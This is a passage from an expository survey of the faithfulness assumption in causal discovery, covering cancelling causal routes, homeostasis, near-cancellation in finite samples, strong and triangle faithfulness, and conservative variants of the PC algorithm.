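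Suppose better roads directly change deaths by −0.2 because they are safer at any given speed. They also increase speeding by 0.5, and each unit of speeding increases deaths by 0.8. Without extra police, the total effect is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If extra police are deployed to halve the effect of better roads on speeding, the total is −0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0, and road quality and deaths are uncorrelated by design.

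Steel replied in a 2006 paper on faithfulness that wanting cancellation doesn't guarantee it. Two further conditions would together be sufficient, though not necessary. The first, "selection", is a process by which the policymaker can move the coefficients towards balance. The second, "homogeneity", means that nothing else makes the coefficients drift at random. A council may aim for no change in deaths, but the weather and the price of fuel also affect how people drive, and the council cannot adjust for everything. According to Steel, exact cancellation has zero probability if each coefficient still varies continuously when the others are held fixed. A policy that coordinated the coefficients perfectly would violate this condition, but a clumsy one would not. Weinberger adds that the coefficients can drift somewhat and still nearly cancel, so the amount of drift matters.

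Weinberger also asks what it means to assign a probability to a coefficient. Within one population, a coefficient is a constant. It can vary only if it depends on something outside the model, such as the number of police. Adding that variable to the graph turns the question about the coefficient's probability into an ordinary question about causes.

More generally, suppose one outside factor determines the effect of roads on speeding, and another determines the effects of roads and speeding on deaths. If the cancellation is no coincidence, these two factors must be correlated. By the causal Markov condition, either one causes the other, they have a common cause, or the researcher has selected cases by a common effect. In the first two situations, the original graph omitted a common cause of speeding and deaths. In Steel's example, whatever makes speeding dangerous affects both the number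 of deaths and the council's decision to hire police, so causal sufficiency already required the researcher to include that factor in the graph.

In the larger graph, which includes the council's decision, faithfulness fails only if the two routes cancel for every decision the council might make. Suppose half of all cities hire the extra police, and the decision is unrelated to road quality. The total effect of road quality on deaths is zero in those cities and 0.2 in the others. It averages 0.1, so road quality and deaths are correlated, as faithfulness requires.

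This reply works well if researchers have data from cities that made different choices. It helps much less if every city in the data hired just enough police, because researchers can't learn anything from a variable that never changes. Weinberger shows that faithfulness can still hold in a suitably enlarged model, but researchers who don't know about the balancing may never think to enlarge it.

The council might instead add police by trial and error until deaths return to their previous level. Deaths would rise at first, but their final number would be independent of the road improvements. Weinberger points out that the police respond to deaths the new roads have already caused, so this is not a case of two cancelling routes. Monthly records could show the rise, which a researcher who compared only the first and last years would miss.

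### Homeostasis and evolution

Living things also keep many quantities within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Running heats the body, for instance, but it also causes sweating, which cools it. If the two effects balanced exactly, running would be independent of body temperature although it affects temperature in two ways. Similarly, when someone opens a window on a cold day, a thermostat turns up the heating, and in the ideal case the room's temperature doesn't change.

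Andersen argues that evolution makes such a balance likely. Even if every combination of strengths had once been equally common, organisms with poorly matched mechanisms would have died sooner and left fewer offspring. The survivors, which are the organisms biologists study, would be concentrated around the balanced values.

The main example is the sea slug. Species that live on reefs, where salinity changes little, adjust by exchanging salt and water with their surroundings. In an estuary, where salinity can change greatly with the tides and seasons, a slug that relied on this method would take in or expel too much of either. Estuary species can also seal off the mantle, the outer layer of the body, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together control sodium and potassium. Andersen concludes that salinity inside the animal is independent of salinity outside it over a wide range.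 If so, the example violates Pearl's requirement of stability as well as faithfulness, because the balance persists when conditions change.

The evidence for exact independence is weaker than this suggests. In the physiological study that Andersen quotes, the concentrations of both ions fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity, so conditions inside the cells still follow the water to some extent. Natural selection also seems unlikely to produce exact balance, since an animal can survive with a small mismatch. Andersen anticipates this kind of reply and says that an inexact balance would mislead researchers just as much if their instruments couldn't distinguish it from an exact one.

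Weinberger treats evolved balance as a form of selection bias. Whether an organism survives depends on both its sweating mechanism and its temperature mechanism, so survival is a collider. Biologists who examine only living organisms condition on that collider, which correlates the strengths of the two mechanisms. In a population that also included the organisms that died, running and temperature would not be independent on average. This explains the cancellation but offers little practical help, because nobody can measure the temperature of animals whose lineages died out long ago.

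Similar cases may be common in other fields. Boone (2019), in *Functional Robustness*, argues from examples in neuroscience that robust systems, which keep working when conditions change or parts fail, tend to violate faithfulness. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, analyses the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by controlling its steam supply. Weinberger distinguishes homeostasis from cancelling routes, and concludes that the usual defences of faithfulness do not apply to homeostasis and that such violations should be widespread.

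In the same paper, Weinberger argues that this does not undermine causal inference, because models at different time scales can still represent the system correctly. The difficulty is choosing the time scale. Andersen notes that if a process returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the instrument will miss the disturbance and the variables will look independent. A faster instrument would solve the problem, but the researcher has to know that one is needed.

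How much this matters depends on how common balanced systems are compared with systems that are missing an arrow. Imagine 1,000 systems of three variables, of which 100 are colliders and 900 have a complete graph like Hesslow's. If none of the 900 cancels exactly, every independence between the two outer variables comes from a collider, and faithfulness always leads to the right graph. If a regulator balances nine of them, 109 systems show the independence, and faithfulness gives the wrong graph for about 8% of those. If regulators balance 300, 400 systems show the independence, and faithfulness is wrong for 75% of them. An economist studying unplanned side effects may be close to the first situation, whereas a physiologist studying body temperature could be close to the last.

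### Coincidences that nobody arranged

Causes could still cancel out even if nothing coordinates the mechanisms. Weinberger calls this a coincidence but does not conclude that it must be improbable, since researchers often have no idea how probable it is. The paper instead offers explanatory and predictive reasons for preferring models that can account for the data without a coincidence. These reasons support faithfulness as a rule for choosing between graphs, and the rule could be reasonable even if the claim that the true graph is always faithful is false.

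Papineau accepts that the claim has exceptions. He once held that causal structure is just a pattern of correlations in a sufficiently large set of variables. On that view, Hesslow's example would be impossible, because there would be no fact about the pill's two effects beyond the correlations that hide them. But the example seems possible, even if an exact balance would be a fluke. Papineau now reduces causation to laws that usually produce correlations between causally linked quantities but can occasionally cancel them out.

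## Near-cancellation in finite samples

Exact cancellation may be rare, but a near-cancellation can look like an exact one in a sample. Suppose the pill's direct effect on thrombosis in Hesslow's example is 0.21 rather than 0.2, so that it no longer exactly cancels the effect through pregnancy. Pills and thrombosis then have a correlation of 0.01, so the true graph is faithful. But a standard test at the 5% level detects a correlation only if the sample correlation exceeds about 2/√n, which is 0.06 for 1,000 women. About 94% of samples of that size would show no significant association. Researchers who took this for independence would infer the false graph, Pills → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis. Even with 40,000 women, the test would miss the association about half the time.

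Lam calls this an "almost" violation of faithfulness. The claim that the true graph is faithful is correct here, but investigators who follow the corresponding rule still choose the wrong graph because they must apply it to independences estimated from data.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A method is pointwise consistent if, for each possible true model, its chance of error falls to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size is enough to keep the chance of error low for every model.

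Suppose a gambler tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased. Enough tosses will reveal any given bias, but smaller biases take more tosses, and no number of tosses is enough to reveal them all. The usual definition of uniform consistency therefore excludes biases smaller than some chosen size. The gambler can calculate in advance that about 32,500 tosses will reveal any bias of at least one percentage point 95% of the time.

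Robins, Scheines and colleagues proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) that, under the Markov and faithfulness conditions alone, causal discovery has pointwise consistent methods but no uniformly consistent ones. This holds even if the methods only have to detect large effects and may sometimes return "no conclusion".

In their first example, an unmeasured common cause increases smoking by 0.9 and reduces later disease by 0.8, while smoking increases disease by 0.72. The correlation between smoking and disease is therefore 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. Faithfulness rules out this exact case, but it allows an effect of 0.721, which gives a correlation of 0.001. Detecting that correlation would take about four million people, and an effect of 0.7201 would take a hundred times as many. However large the sample, there is a faithful model in which smoking greatly increases disease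 but the data look as if smoking has no effect.

The problem also arises under causal sufficiency if researchers do not know which variables come first. To adapt another of the paper's examples, suppose two unrelated genes each slightly affect cholesterol, and cholesterol has a correlation of 0.5 with blood pressure. The genes are correlated with blood pressure if cholesterol affects blood pressure, but not if blood pressure affects cholesterol. If each gene has a correlation of only 0.01 with cholesterol, its correlation with blood pressure is either 0.005 or zero, and researchers would need about 160,000 people to have an even chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more if the genes had weaker effects. The difficulty in this example comes entirely from weak effects, not from near-cancellation.

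The theorem covers every method, including Bayesian ones and those that score whole graphs. A randomised trial avoids the problem, because randomisation removes the arrow from the common cause to smoking. The effect of smoking then equals its association with disease, and uniformly consistent tests of association exist.

A Bayesian could reply that requiring uniform consistency gives too much weight to the worst case. As the sample grows, the models that could still mislead researchers lie closer to exact cancellation. A fixed, smooth prior over the causal strengths assigns those models less probability, so a researcher who uses one eventually reaches the right answer. Robins and colleagues accept this, but point out that the prior matters a great deal at any actual sample size. If the prior probability that there is no hidden common cause is very low relative to the sample size, the Bayesian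 test is also inconclusive.

### Strong faithfulness

One remedy is to assume that near-cancellation does not happen. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes proposed this in 2003, in a paper now online as *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012). For linear models with normal noise, a distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a Markovian graph if

|ρ(X, Y | Z)| > λ

whenever Z does not d-separate X from Y. Here ρ is the partial correlation and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness.

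Zhang and Spirtes proved that this assumption makes it possible to identify the Markov equivalence class with uniform consistency, however small λ is. A graph has only finitely many partial correlations, and each is now either zero or larger than λ, so a large enough sample makes it likely that all the tests tell these two cases apart correctly.

Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, extended this kind of guarantee to very large sets of variables. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between two variables whenever it finds a set of other variables conditional on which they are independent. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that the algorithm finds the right adjacencies with probability approaching 1, even if the number of variables grows as any fixed power of the sample size. The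 result assumes that each variable has few neighbours compared with the sample size, and that the nonzero partial correlations do not shrink too fast as the sample grows.

They describe these two requirements as "rather minimal". But in their simulations every arrow had a positive strength between 0.1 and 1, so two routes from a cause to its effect could never cancel each other. Associations conditional on other variables could still cancel.

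Strong faithfulness also rules out weak arrows, which some purposes don't require. Zhang and Spirtes offered a milder condition, requiring the partial correlation between two variables to be at least some fixed fraction of the strength of any arrow between them. A small correlation then means a small effect, but methods have to return "no conclusion" more often. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, limited a similar requirement to triangles, which are sets of three mutually adjacent variables. According to *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023), researchers can orient fewer arrows as a result.

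For some graphs, strong faithfulness is impossible unless λ is small. If a variable has k independent causes, the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most 1, so the correlations cannot all exceed 1/√k. For example, no distribution is 0.1-strong-faithful to a graph in which one variable has 100 independent causes.

### The volume of near-cancellation

In Hesslow's example, the effects cancel exactly on the surface a + bc = 0, which has zero volume, but the region around it where they nearly cancel has positive volume.

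Suppose a, b and c are each uniform between −1 and 1. For fixed b and c, |a + bc| is below 0.1 when a lies within 0.1 of −bc. This interval has length 0.2, a tenth of a's range, though part of it falls outside that range when bc is within 0.1 of −1 or 1. Near-cancellation therefore occurs in just under 10% of models. If each noise term has a variance of 1, a + bc is the covariance between pills and thrombosis. Their correlation is slightly smaller in absolute value, and it falls below 0.1 in about 11.5% of models.

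In a complete graph on three variables, strong faithfulness requires each pair's partial correlation to exceed λ both with and without conditioning on the third variable. At least one of the three arrows has a strength below 0.1 in 27% of models, and one arrow that weak is enough to make one of these six partial correlations too small.

With p variables there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and one can condition each pair on any subset of the other p − 2 variables. The total is

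p(p − 1)/2 × 2^(p − 2),

which is 80 for five variables and 11,520 for ten. In a complete graph, each of these 11,520 correlations has its own surface of exact cancellation, and strong faithfulness excludes a layer around every one.

### How often strong faithfulness fails

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how much of the space these layers fill. They assumed linear effects, strengths uniform between −1 and 1, and normal noise with a variance of 1. For three types of graph, they proved that the share of models that fail is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^m, where m depends on the graph. With ten variables, m is 9 for a tree, 46 for a ring and 1,032 for a graph with eight parallel routes. The bounds are then:

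| Graph with ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: every variable but the first has exactly one parent | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Ring: a chain, plus an arrow from its first variable to its last | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| Parallel routes: one cause affects one outcome through eight intermediate variables | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

A tree has only one path between any two variables, so effects can't cancel along different paths, and models fail only because of weak arrows. The other two graphs have several paths, which gives their models many more ways to fail.

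They also simulated random graphs with three, five and ten variables, 10,000 for each setting. With ten variables and an average of only two neighbours each, nearly all models failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at 0.01, and about 70% failed at 0.001. By the rough rule λ = 2/√n, these thresholds correspond to sample sizes of 400, 40,000 and four million. The failure rate rose with the number of variables and the density of the graph.

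Failures would matter less if they involved only weak effects, which researchers might not mind missing. Uhler and colleagues checked this by repeating the simulations with every effect's strength at least 0.25, then 0.5, then 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced failures in trees and helped somewhat in rings, but it made almost no difference in graphs with parallel routes or in dense random graphs, because strong effects in those graphs often nearly cancel.

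A model counts as failing if even one of its partial correlations is too small, including one that a search may never test. However, the failure rate for general ten-variable graphs fell only slightly when the simulations counted only the correlations the PC algorithm needs to find the adjacencies. The assumption that strengths are uniformly distributed is a more serious limitation. Failures would be more common if most strengths were near zero, and less common if most were near −1 or 1. Nobody knows how strengths are distributed in nature, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often real systems fail. The simulations do show that the lower limit on correlations that Kalisch and Bühlmann considered minimal can be very demanding.

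Nonlinear models seem to have the same problem. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated random nonlinear models and used rank correlations to estimate λ for each. Even with six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half the models were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

They then used 90 datasets on five variables to test how much this matters. Small neural networks generated the data, and networks of the same form estimated how well every possible set of parents predicted each variable. They scored every possible graph, so the search could not miss the best-scoring one. They recovered the right equivalence class for 26 datasets with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500, and 35 with 8,000. The datasets that needed 8,000 samples all had an estimated λ below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 averaged around 0.2. The unsuccessful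 searches were often partly right. With 8,000 samples, the average result across all 90 datasets had just under two errors, in graphs with about eight arrows.

### What remains of the measure-zero defence

The theorems about exact cancellation still hold, and Zhang and Spirtes point out that a version of them applies to strong faithfulness. For any given graph and any smooth distribution of strengths, a small enough λ makes the probability of failure as low as one likes. But researchers can't choose λ freely, because their sample size determines how small a correlation they can detect. This defence therefore shows only that, for a given graph, some sample size would probably be large enough. In the simulations by Uhler and colleagues, four million observations would still have been too few for most sparse ten-variable models.

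The argument from independent mechanisms also becomes weaker. Unrelated processes would almost never match exactly, but in the uniform example they match to within 0.1 by chance about a tenth of the time. Defenders of faithfulness in finite samples therefore need another reason to think real effects are far from cancelling, such as knowing that all routes between two variables work in the same direction.

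### Covariance-faithfulness as a rival assumption

Faithfulness also has an alternative, covariance-faithfulness, which concerns zero partial correlations rather than independences. Both assumptions identify the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. Kugler and colleagues use two models to show how relying on the wrong one leads to a wrong graph.

In the earlier example, where X3 = 2X1 − X2 + N3 and the noise is not normal, faithfulness holds but covariance-faithfulness fails. An investigator who relied on covariance-faithfulness would infer the collider X2 → X1 ← X3, although X1 causes both X2 and X3.

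The second model is covariance-faithful but not faithful. X1 is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and N2 and N3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. All three are independent. The other equations are:

- X2 = −3 + N2, plus 3 if X1 = 2
- X3 = −3 + sign(X2) × N3, plus 1 if X1 > 0

X2 affects X3 only by sometimes reversing the sign of N3. Since N3 is equally likely to be −1 or 1, reversing it leaves its distribution unchanged, so X2 and X3 are independent given X1. But their partial correlation given X1 is about −0.13, because subtracting a straight-line effect of X1 leaves some of X1's influence in place. An investigator who relied on faithfulness would leave out the arrow from X2 to X3.

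Although neither assumption implies the other, the two mistakes differ in practical importance. In the first model, the investigator would wrongly expect changes in X2 to affect X1. In the second, forcing X2 to any value it normally takes would not change the distribution of X3, so someone who left out the arrow would still predict the results correctly.

Kugler and colleagues also compared three algorithms on simulated linear data. FLOP looks for the graph with the best balance between fit and number of parameters, and its designers assumed normal noise. It identifies only an equivalence class, so the researchers picked a graph from that class at random. DirectLiNGAM uses non-normal noise to work out the direction of every arrow. VarSortRegress assumes that variables later in the causal order have larger variances. In the main comparisons, the researchers used 50 variables, 1,000 samples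 and 50 graphs per setting, and counted the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph.

On random graphs with an average of four parents per variable and non-normal noise, FLOP did better than DirectLiNGAM, although the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions and violated FLOP's. The equivalence classes were small, so FLOP had few directions to guess. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains without colliders, where each class contained 50 graphs. FLOP found the right adjacencies in these chains but had to guess the directions.

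FLOP became much less accurate as the graphs became denser. In the densest ones, it found wrong graphs that scored at least as well as the true graph, so a more thorough search would not have helped. Kugler and colleagues suggest that failures of strong faithfulness explain this, since partial correlations tend to shrink as variables gain more parents. DirectLiNGAM failed when the noise was close to normal. VarSortRegress improved on 20-variable chains as the arrows became stronger. In one setting, FLOP came closer to the true graph, but DirectLiNGAM's graphs were more useful for estimating causal effects.

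Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers choose assumptions largely by convention, and they cite neglected alternatives as support. FLOP's designers could have assumed only covariance-faithfulness, which would also have covered many nonlinear and non-normal models. Researchers could also assume that the true graph is the only member of its equivalence class, or that variances increase along the causal order. Common simulations often come close to satisfying both assumptions, yet researchers tend to treat the increasing variances as a flaw to remove from their tests.

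They also find pointwise consistency unhelpful as a standard, because any procedure can be made pointwise consistent by running it alongside a consistent method and keeping whichever graph scores better.

The comparison supports their demand that researchers state when each assumption is likely to fail, but it is less clear that the preference for faithfulness is only a convention. Replacing income with its logarithm, for instance, leaves every independence unchanged but can change which partial correlations are zero. Covariance-faithfulness, unlike faithfulness, can therefore hold on one scale and fail on another, even though the causal structure is the same. But partial correlations are much easier to estimate than general conditional independences, which matters when the sample is limited.

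## Weaker forms of faithfulness

Faithfulness requires the true graph to entail every independence in the distribution. But search procedures use only some of those independences, so a failure that involves the others does no harm. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2006; online 2012) identifies the two parts of faithfulness that the PC algorithm relies on and shows that researchers can test one of them instead of assuming it.

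Adjacency faithfulness states that if an arrow joins two variables in the true graph, they are dependent given every set of the other variables. Orientation faithfulness concerns unshielded triples, in which X and Z are both adjacent to Y but not to each other:

- if Y is a collider, X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y;
- if Y is the middle of a chain or fork, X and Z are dependent given every set that does not contain Y.

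### How the PC algorithm uses them

Take Pearl's garden and add a fifth variable, Slippery, with an arrow from Wet. Suppose a researcher knows every independence among the five variables but not the graph. PC works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives ten links.
2. Test each pair without conditioning on anything. All ten pairs are dependent, so every link stays.
3. Condition on one variable at a time. Rain and Sprinkler are independent given Season, and Slippery is independent of Season, Rain and Sprinkler given Wet. Remove those four links.
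4. Condition on two variables at a time. Season and Wet are independent given Rain and Sprinkler, so remove that link too. No variable now has enough neighbours for a test with three, so stop.
5. For each unshielded triple, look up the set that separated its two ends. Season separated Rain from Sprinkler. That set leaves out Wet, so Wet is a collider between them. It includes Season, so Season is not.
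6. Add any arrows that follow. Wet is not a collider between Rain and Slippery, and an arrow already runs from Rain to Wet, so the last link must be Wet → Slippery.

The directions of the two links at Season remain undetermined, so all three graphs in the true graph's equivalence class are still possible. At every step, PC conditions only on variables that are still linked to one of the two variables it is testing.

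Adjacency faithfulness justifies removing a link after finding one separating set. Orientation faithfulness justifies using only that set in step 5, because any other separating set would then lead to the same result.

PC needs nothing more from faithfulness, as Zhang and Spirtes point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008). In a chain W → X → Y → Z, W and Z might be independent even though each variable depends on the one before it, which would violate faithfulness. But W and Z are neither adjacent nor the two ends of a triple, so PC still finds the right links and makes no mistake about their directions.

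### Conservative PC

Zhang and Spirtes borrow an example in which PC does go wrong. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he uses his left hand instead. The graph is Bite → Press → Explosion, where Press has the values "right", "left" and "none". The bite affects which hand presses the detonator, and pressing it affects whether the bomb explodes. But either hand works equally well, so the explosion is independent of the bite.

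Adjacency faithfulness holds here, but orientation faithfulness fails because Bite and Explosion are independent both with and without conditioning on Press. PC first tests the pair without conditioning and removes the link between them. Because the separating set is empty, and so does not contain Press, PC returns the collider Bite → Press ← Explosion. In this graph the explosion causes the terrorist to press the button, and more data would not correct the mistake. Zhang and Spirtes trace the failure to the choice of variables. There is only one route from Bite to Explosion, so no routes cancel, and the usual argument that exact cancellation is improbable does not apply.

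Ramsey and colleagues proposed a modified algorithm, conservative PC, which finds the links in the same way but checks more sets before it assigns directions. For each unshielded triple, it tests every set of variables linked to one end, and every set linked to the other. It then applies three rules:

- if none of the separating sets contains the middle variable, the triple is a collider;
- if all of them contain it, the triple is a chain or fork;
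- if some do and some do not, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous.

In the detonator example, the empty set and the set containing Press both separate Bite from Explosion, so the triple is ambiguous. The output covers the collider, the fork and the two chains, and the true graph is among these four.

The check is reliable because the Markov condition guarantees that at least one separating set gives the right answer, even though others can give the wrong one. The parents of one end variable always separate it from the other end, and they include the middle variable in a chain or fork but not in a collider. Given the Markov condition, adjacency faithfulness and perfect knowledge of the independences, every link and arrow that conservative PC returns is correct.

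Most score-based methods, which balance fit against the number of parameters, would be less cautious. Ramsey and colleagues note that if a collider produced this same pattern among three discrete variables, such a method would choose a chain or fork, because those structures need fewer parameters.

Conservative PC also helps when the true graph is faithful. Ramsey and colleagues simulated linear models with normal noise, 5 to 100 variables and 1,000 cases. Conservative PC drew far fewer false arrowheads than PC, missed about as many true ones, and took only slightly longer. It marked about 30% of unshielded triples as ambiguous in sparser graphs and 40% in denser ones. The comparison somewhat favoured a cautious method, because they chose coefficients so that about one in twenty was within 0.001 of zero, to produce near-failures of faithfulness.

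Zhang and Spirtes explain the improvement in terms of uniform consistency. Suppose researchers know that X – Y – Z is an unshielded triple, but not that it is a chain with one weak arrow. X and Z are then nearly independent, and PC treats a failure to detect their dependence as evidence of a collider. However large the sample, an arrow can be weak enough to cause this error. Conservative PC infers a collider only if a test also finds X and Z dependent given Y. In a chain, that result would be a false positive, and researchers can keep false positives rare whatever the strengths of the arrows. Conservative PC is therefore uniformly consistent about directions if the links are right, although no method is uniformly consistent for the whole task under faithfulness alone.

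### Detectable and undetectable failures

A failure of faithfulness is detectable if no graph is faithful to the distribution. It is undetectable if some graph is faithful but the true one is not, as in Hesslow's example, where a graph with a false collider fits the distribution perfectly. This assumes that the Markov condition holds and that the distribution is known exactly.

Zhang and Spirtes adapt a detectable case from Pearl. Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they differ. The true graph is Coin 1 → Bell ← Coin 2. If the first coin lands heads, the chance that the bell rings is

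0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,

and it is the same if the coin lands tails. The bell is therefore independent of each coin, and the coins are independent of each other. Yet any two of the three variables are dependent given the third. When the bell rings, for instance, the coins differ 80% of the time. The pattern of independences would be the same if the bell always rang when the coins matched and never rang otherwise.

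Nine of the 25 graphs on three variables are Markovian for this distribution. Six are the complete graphs, which entail no independences. The other three are colliders, one with each variable in the middle, and each correctly entails that its two ends are independent. The remaining 16 graphs each entail that some pair is independent given the third variable, which is false. A faithful graph would have to entail all three pairwise independences and nothing else. None of the nine entails more than one of these, so no graph is faithful.

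Neither version of PC would reveal the problem by itself. Both start by testing pairs without conditioning, so they would remove all three links and return a graph with no arrows. Conservative PC checks only triples, and none would be left. The researcher would have to notice that the result is not Markovian, because it wrongly entails that the coins are independent given the bell.

This failure does depend on exact numbers, because the bell would be associated with the first coin if the second were biased. Fair coins have zero volume among all possible coins, but people deliberately make coins fair.

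A cancellation can be detectable too. Suppose researchers studying the pill also measure blood flow, and that pregnancy affects thrombosis only through blood flow. If the pill's two effects on thrombosis still cancel, a faithful graph would have to link the variables in a line, in the order pill, pregnancy, blood flow, thrombosis. Whichever way the arrows pointed, pregnancy and thrombosis would be independent, either outright or given blood flow. But they are dependent in both cases, because the pill affects both pregnancy and thrombosis. The failure of faithfulness is therefore detectable, which it was not before the researchers measured blood flow.

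### Triangle faithfulness

The extra variable makes this difference because it breaks up a triangle. Triangle faithfulness applies the two requirements of orientation faithfulness to three mutually adjacent variables. If Y is a collider between X and Z, X and Z must be dependent given every set that contains Y. If Y is not a collider, they must be dependent given every set without Y. In both cases the path through Y is open, so it and the arrow between X and Z both contribute to their association. X and Z can be independent only if some such contributions cancel.

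Zhang and Spirtes proved in 2008 that every undetectable failure of faithfulness is also a failure of triangle faithfulness. The theorem assumes the Markov condition and SGS-minimality, which means that deleting arrows from the true graph never leaves a Markovian graph. Let G be the true graph and H a different graph that is faithful to the distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Every independence that G entails holds in the distribution, so H entails it too. Two variables that are not adjacent in G are therefore not adjacent in H.
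2. Delete from G any arrow between variables that are not adjacent in H. If the result had the same unshielded colliders as H, it would be equivalent to H and therefore Markovian. Either G would then be faithful after all, or it would violate SGS-minimality. So for some triple X – Y – Z, unshielded in H, Y is a collider in one graph but not in the other.
3. Suppose Y is a collider in G. Because Y is not a collider in H, X and Z are independent given some set that contains Y, but not given any set without it. If X and Z were not adjacent in G, G would entail that they are independent given a set without Y. They must therefore be adjacent in G, which makes the triple a triangle, and their independence given a set that contains Y violates triangle faithfulness. The reverse case is similar.

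The theorem weakens some objections to faithfulness. The detonator example contains no triangle, so its violation of faithfulness is detectable. Zhang and Spirtes reach the same conclusion about a furnace that warms a room now but does not affect the room's temperature much later, because a thermostat compensates. But running, sweating and body temperature form a triangle, as do road quality, speeding and deaths, so researchers who measured only the three variables in either system could not detect an exact balance. Sparse graphs are safer because they tend to contain fewer triangles.

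The distinction also exposes a gap in the argument that faithfulness follows from a preference for simplicity. The preference favours a faithful graph if one exists, because that graph is simpler than any Markovian graph outside its equivalence class, but it gives no reason to think that one exists. In the bell example, an investigator who followed the rule "reject unfaithful graphs" would reject all nine candidates, including the true one.

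### What each condition costs

Zhang and Spirtes (2015), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, examine what researchers lose by weakening the faithfulness assumption. In their account, faithfulness reduces the number of candidate graphs, saves computation, and makes smaller samples sufficient.

Weaker conditions work better in the first role. The table shows how they apply to the bell, the detonator and the earlier example in which X2 is the number of heads from two coins.

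| Condition added to the Markov condition | Graphs left: number of heads | Graphs left: detonator | Graphs left: bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjacency faithfulness | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Triangle faithfulness and SGS-minimality | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A zero means the condition fails detectably. Where a faithful graph exists, as in the first example, the weaker conditions leave exactly the same candidates as faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes proved this using a still weaker condition, P-minimality, which rules out a graph if another Markovian graph entails all its independences and more. A faithful graph entails every independence in the distribution, so P-minimality rules out any Markovian graph that entails fewer, and only faithful graphs remain. P-minimality always leaves at least one candidate, whereas triangle faithfulness leaves none in one of Zhang and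 Spirtes's four-variable examples.

Some parts of faithfulness are not useful alone. Orientation faithfulness always leaves at least one candidate graph, but Lam points out that this is because complete graphs, which contain no unshielded triples, satisfy it trivially. SGS-minimality without triangle faithfulness typically leaves many more candidate graphs than faithfulness does.

The stronger conditions reduce computation. An older procedure, the SGS algorithm, tests each pair of variables conditional on every subset of the others. With 30 variables, that can require 2^28, or about 268 million, tests for a single pair. PC's computation grows roughly as p^q, where p is the number of variables and q is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. Conservative PC has the same bound, so adjacency faithfulness preserves most of the reduction.

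Under triangle faithfulness, two adjacent variables may be independent, so PC could remove a true link and then overlook conditioning sets that it needed to test. Spirtes and Zhang designed a slower algorithm, Very Conservative SGS, that is correct under triangle faithfulness and SGS-minimality. It tests every conditioning set, then checks whether all the graphs compatible with its result are Markovian. Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer instead made conservative PC more robust in simulations by adding elements of a search that scores whole graphs.

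Testing small sets also requires less data. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10^30 combinations of values, so a sample of a million would contain almost none of them. With a few thousand cases of discrete data, tests usually have too little power once they condition on more than four or five variables. Geneticists, who may have thousands of variables and only dozens of samples, can still use PC but not the SGS algorithm. Conservative PC keeps much of this advantage because it conditions only on neighbours, but Very Conservative SGS does not.

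These savings are reasons to adopt faithfulness as a working rule when data or computing time is short, but they are not evidence that the true graph is faithful. Zhang and Spirtes do not argue that the savings justify faithfulness.

Researchers who want guarantees for finite samples need a stronger assumption about triangles, such as the k-triangle-faithfulness described earlier. Spirtes and Zhang showed that, for linear models with normal noise, this assumption restores uniform consistency in estimating the causal strengths that the equivalence class determines. They also showed that it does so for the class itself, in what *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* describes as a weakened sense. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the approach to distributions of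 any form, but leaves open whether it would work with unmeasured common causes.

### Dependence that takes three variables to see

Triangle faithfulness tolerates the bell example but says nothing specific about how to find the bell's causes. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, propose a condition for such cases, called 2-adjacency faithfulness. If X and Y are adjacent in the true graph, it requires one of the following:

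- X and Y are dependent given every set of other variables, as adjacency faithfulness requires;
- X, Y and some third variable show the bell's pattern, in which any two are dependent given the third, whatever else one conditions on.

The third variable must be a parent or child of X, or another parent of one of X's children. The second option applies only where ordinary pairwise dependence is missing.

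Marx and colleagues proved that the bell's pattern always involves a collider among the three variables. But the pattern is symmetrical, so it can't show which variable is the collider. Complete graphs also satisfy the condition, but adding SGS-minimality rules them out and leaves three graphs, each with a different variable as the collider.

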